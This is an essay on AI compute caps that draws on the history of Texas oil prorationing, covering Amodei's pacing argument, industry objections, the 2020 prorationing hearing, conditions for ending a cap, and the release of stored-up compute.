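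In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that commercial competition creates a race to the bottom, and that developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. He wants a law because nothing else would bind every company. He opposes a halt, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic has already accepted some of the drawbacks of caution by delaying the start of its next model's training for six weeks.

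Amodei answers the charge of capture by saying that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or level of training spending. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, Kahn (2026) mostly sides with him. Sacks had compared an AI regulator to the offices that license American drivers, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China went ahead without such delays. Kahn replies that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, though big chains probably find the rules easier to follow.

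Sacks's point about fixed costs works well against rules that impose the same paperwork on everyone. It is weaker against a compute cap with a high threshold, because small developers would be exempt and the burden on the others would grow with their compute. But a start-up would have to cross the threshold to catch the leaders, and it could then no longer put nearly all its chips into research. Serious challengers, rather than makers of small custom models, therefore have the most to fear from a cap.

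The leaders' interest in a cap is a reason to check its details carefully, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary. The oil companies that wanted limits also profited from them, but the waste at Hendrick was real.

Sacks's alternative is for the companies to slow down voluntarily, which he told them in September to do without asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rely on product liability instead of government approval. The European Union is extending strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026. Liability works well when a company can pay for the harm it causes, but it would do little to deter a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth or left nobody able to sue.

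The voluntary route soon ran into trouble as well when, on 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow down when they publicly endorsed Amodei's first essay on pacing. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies settling the matter among themselves, not to their asking the government for regulation.

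### Who would lose?

The plaintiffs say the slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Customers would have a similar complaint about a legal cap. They might get cheaper access to existing models but would wait longer for better ones. Someone waiting for a medical discovery could lose far more than the price of a subscription.

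Chip makers might lose less than expected, depending on the form of the cap. If a company may use only 15 per cent of its compute for capabilities R&D, it has to buy 100 chips to get 15 more for that research, so the rule could even increase sales. Under a fixed national total, buying more chips would not allow the industry to do more research, and sales would depend on customers' demand for computing.

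A sudden cap would threaten investors in data centres most. In 2020 Sidley wrote that a cut in output could cause Texas oil companies to miss the minimum volumes they had promised to pipelines, breach their loan terms, or lose leases that required them to keep drilling. Similarly, a developer with a long contract for chips would still have to pay for them even if neither its researchers nor its customers could use them. Advance notice would reduce these losses but would also let companies rush through training before the cap began.

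### How Texas stopped

Prorationing ended without a repeal, when the market demand factor reached 100 per cent. In the invented month from earlier, exempt wells supplied 1.0 million barrels a day and the schedules of the others added up to 5.0 million. If demand rises from 3.0 million to 6.0 million,

market demand factor = (6.0 − 1.0) ÷ 5.0 = 1, or 100 per cent.

Once demand catches up with what the wells can supply, every well may produce its scheduled maximum and the market-demand limit has no effect. The scarcity rent created by the limit also disappears, so owners no longer have that rent to defend. Texas reached this point in March 1972.

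The state kept its physical limits on wells and its power to treat output above market demand as waste. That power still covers every field that produces at least 10,000 barrels a day.

### The 2020 attempt to bring it back

In spring 2020 the Covid-19 pandemic cut demand for oil in an already oversupplied market, and prices collapsed. On 30 March two producers, Pioneer and Parsley, filed a motion asking the Commission to use its old power to limit production. According to The Texas Lawbook's *Impressions from the TRRC's Historic Decision Against Prorationing* (2020), they asked it to determine the reasonable market demand for oil, consider whether waste was occurring or about to occur, and order a cut if one was appropriate.

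The industry was divided between supporters, who thought the emergency justified extraordinary intervention, and opponents, who wanted the market to adjust by itself. More than 200 people, companies and groups sent in comments. On 14 April over 50 of them spoke at an online hearing that lasted ten hours and drew more than 20,000 viewers.

Ryan Sitton, one of the three commissioners, then published a draft order that would have cut the state's output by 20 per cent, or about 1 million barrels a day, until world demand rose above 85 million. Operators producing less than 1,000 barrels a day would have been exempt. The cut would have applied only if other states and countries together reduced their output by 4 million barrels a day.

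The commissioners met again on 21 April but did not vote. They wanted more time to make sure an order would survive in court, and the chairman, Wayne Christian, wanted to speak to regulators elsewhere. Christian had expressed reservations "as a free-market conservative" even before the motion.

On 5 May Christian and Christi Craddick dismissed it by two votes to one. Christian said that other states and countries were unwilling to make cuts, that companies should act independently in their own interests, and that having a remedy was not reason enough to use it. Sitton, who knew the order lacked support, complained that the Commission had never properly determined whether waste was occurring. He would have preferred a more analytical, less philosophical discussion. Christian thought the hearings had given them plenty of opportunity to decide. The commissioners agreed on smaller measures, such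 as waiving fees and making it easier to store oil.

The law was barely an obstacle in 2020, but the Commission took 36 days to decide not to act. In May 1956, it had cut output from six fields after an emergency hearing about one buyer. Monthly orders were routine then, and nobody had to argue about whether Texas should ration oil at all, which had become the main argument by 2020.

This episode suggests that Congress should not expect much from an emergency power that an AI regulator never uses. But one episode cannot show how much the lost routine mattered, since Christian and Craddick might have voted the same way with perfect data. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting its proposals now, starting with a requirement that companies spend 5 to 20 per cent of their compute on safety, so that working versions are ready if needed at short notice. It also warns against waiting until AI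 can fully automate programming, because the government might change its mind, or recognise the milestone only after AI had passed more dangerous ones.

### What would tell a regulator to stop?

The Texas limit faded away, but somebody would have to decide that the danger had passed before a compute cap could end. As developers' demand for compute grew, the cap would become more restrictive, and no amount of demand would show that training had become safe.

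*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how earlier agreements provide for their own ending. Its eight cases include nuclear and biological weapons treaties, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties. None sets a condition for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. They mainly explain how a country can leave early.

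Early withdrawal from arms treaties has often caused trouble. The Washington treaty, which limited the size of warships, let any member end it with two years' notice, and Japan eventually gave that notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United Nations still does not recognise its withdrawal.

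Finke imagines a limit on training compute that NATO countries and China have signed, and asks what should allow them to raise it. A good condition would have four properties:

- **Accuracy.** It reflects whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies are trying to manipulate it.
- **Verifiability.** All the countries can agree on whether the condition has been met.
- **Sovereignty.** A country can still leave if its view of the risks changes.
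- **Precedent.** Earlier agreements have used something like it successfully.

Finke considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and rates several conditions:

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
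| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress in safety gets the best rating for accuracy, but nobody knows exactly what evidence to require. One option is a test in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. Finke describes a case in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none of them succeeded on all ten test questions. After the system opened to the public, several people did so within five days. A country that had raised its cap after the first test would have acted too early.

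Counting incidents is easier, and one database recorded 370 of them in 2025. But few incidents among restricted models would be weak evidence of what stronger ones would do, and someone who wanted the cap to stay could cause incidents deliberately. Companies with valuable permits would have a motive to keep the cap, though they would be much more likely to lobby for it than to resort to sabotage. Auctioning permits for short periods would weaken this motive, since no company would own a permanent share of the rent.

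### Sunset dates and reviews

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the countries could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, because the main worry is that a country outside the agreement will suddenly build one.

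The plan sensibly gives people time to work out what they do not yet know, but its weak point is the deadline. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a country that wants to resume training can reject every proposed condition and wait. Companies could also spend the final months preparing, as Finke acknowledges, and would know exactly when to lobby. Five years is long compared with the period in Gan's model, where two years of growing compute cut a follower's catch-up time from 12 months to under six.

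Congress would face the same choice of default in a domestic law. A sunset date would end the cap unless Congress renewed it, while a scheduled review would leave it in place unless somebody changed it. People who mainly fear a catastrophe will prefer the review, and those who mainly fear a permanent cartel will prefer the sunset. Texas gave its Commission a permanent power but had its orders last only a month, so the Commission had to keep justifying its limits but never had to ask the legislature to renew its power. A compute regulator could do the same with longer orders, perhaps lasting a year, so that developers could plan their training.

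### The release of stored-up compute

Companies would probably keep buying chips under a cap, because they could use them to serve customers. When the cap ended, they could switch those chips to research almost immediately.

In the earlier example, frontier developers have 2 million H100s, and a cap lets them use 300,000 for capabilities R&D. If their number of chips doubled every six months, they would have 32 million after two years. If the cap then expired and they put 64 per cent into R&D, the number of chips used for it would jump from 300,000 to about 20 million, a 68-fold increase. Texas's limits never held back so much oil relative to what they allowed. At the 1965 factor of 29 per cent, a prorated well could have produced 3.4 times as much without the limit, and the factor took about seven years to reach 100 per cent.

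The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and worries that it could cause extremely rapid progress if an international agreement collapsed. The group worries less about a domestic cap, which it expects to last only about a year if China does not join.

Gan finds that the jump could also reduce the danger in some cases. Suppose a company pauses, learns nothing about safety, and then resumes with more chips. The effect on the total danger is

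change = danger of running the current model during the pause − danger avoided by passing later stages faster.

The company spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a pause lowers the risk if it starts before month 12.8 and raises it if it starts later. This assumes that the danger of each step forward grows only in proportion to speed. It seems quite likely to grow faster when research speeds up many times over, since people would have much less time to notice a problem. The jump could then add to the risk even after an early pause.

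A gradual release would be safer. If the regulator let the developers' allowance double every three months, the allowance would take about 18 months to grow from 300,000 chips to 20 million, and the regulator would have six opportunities to test the new models and stop the increases. The law would have to provide for these steps from the start, because a regulator whose powers expired with the cap could not slow the release.
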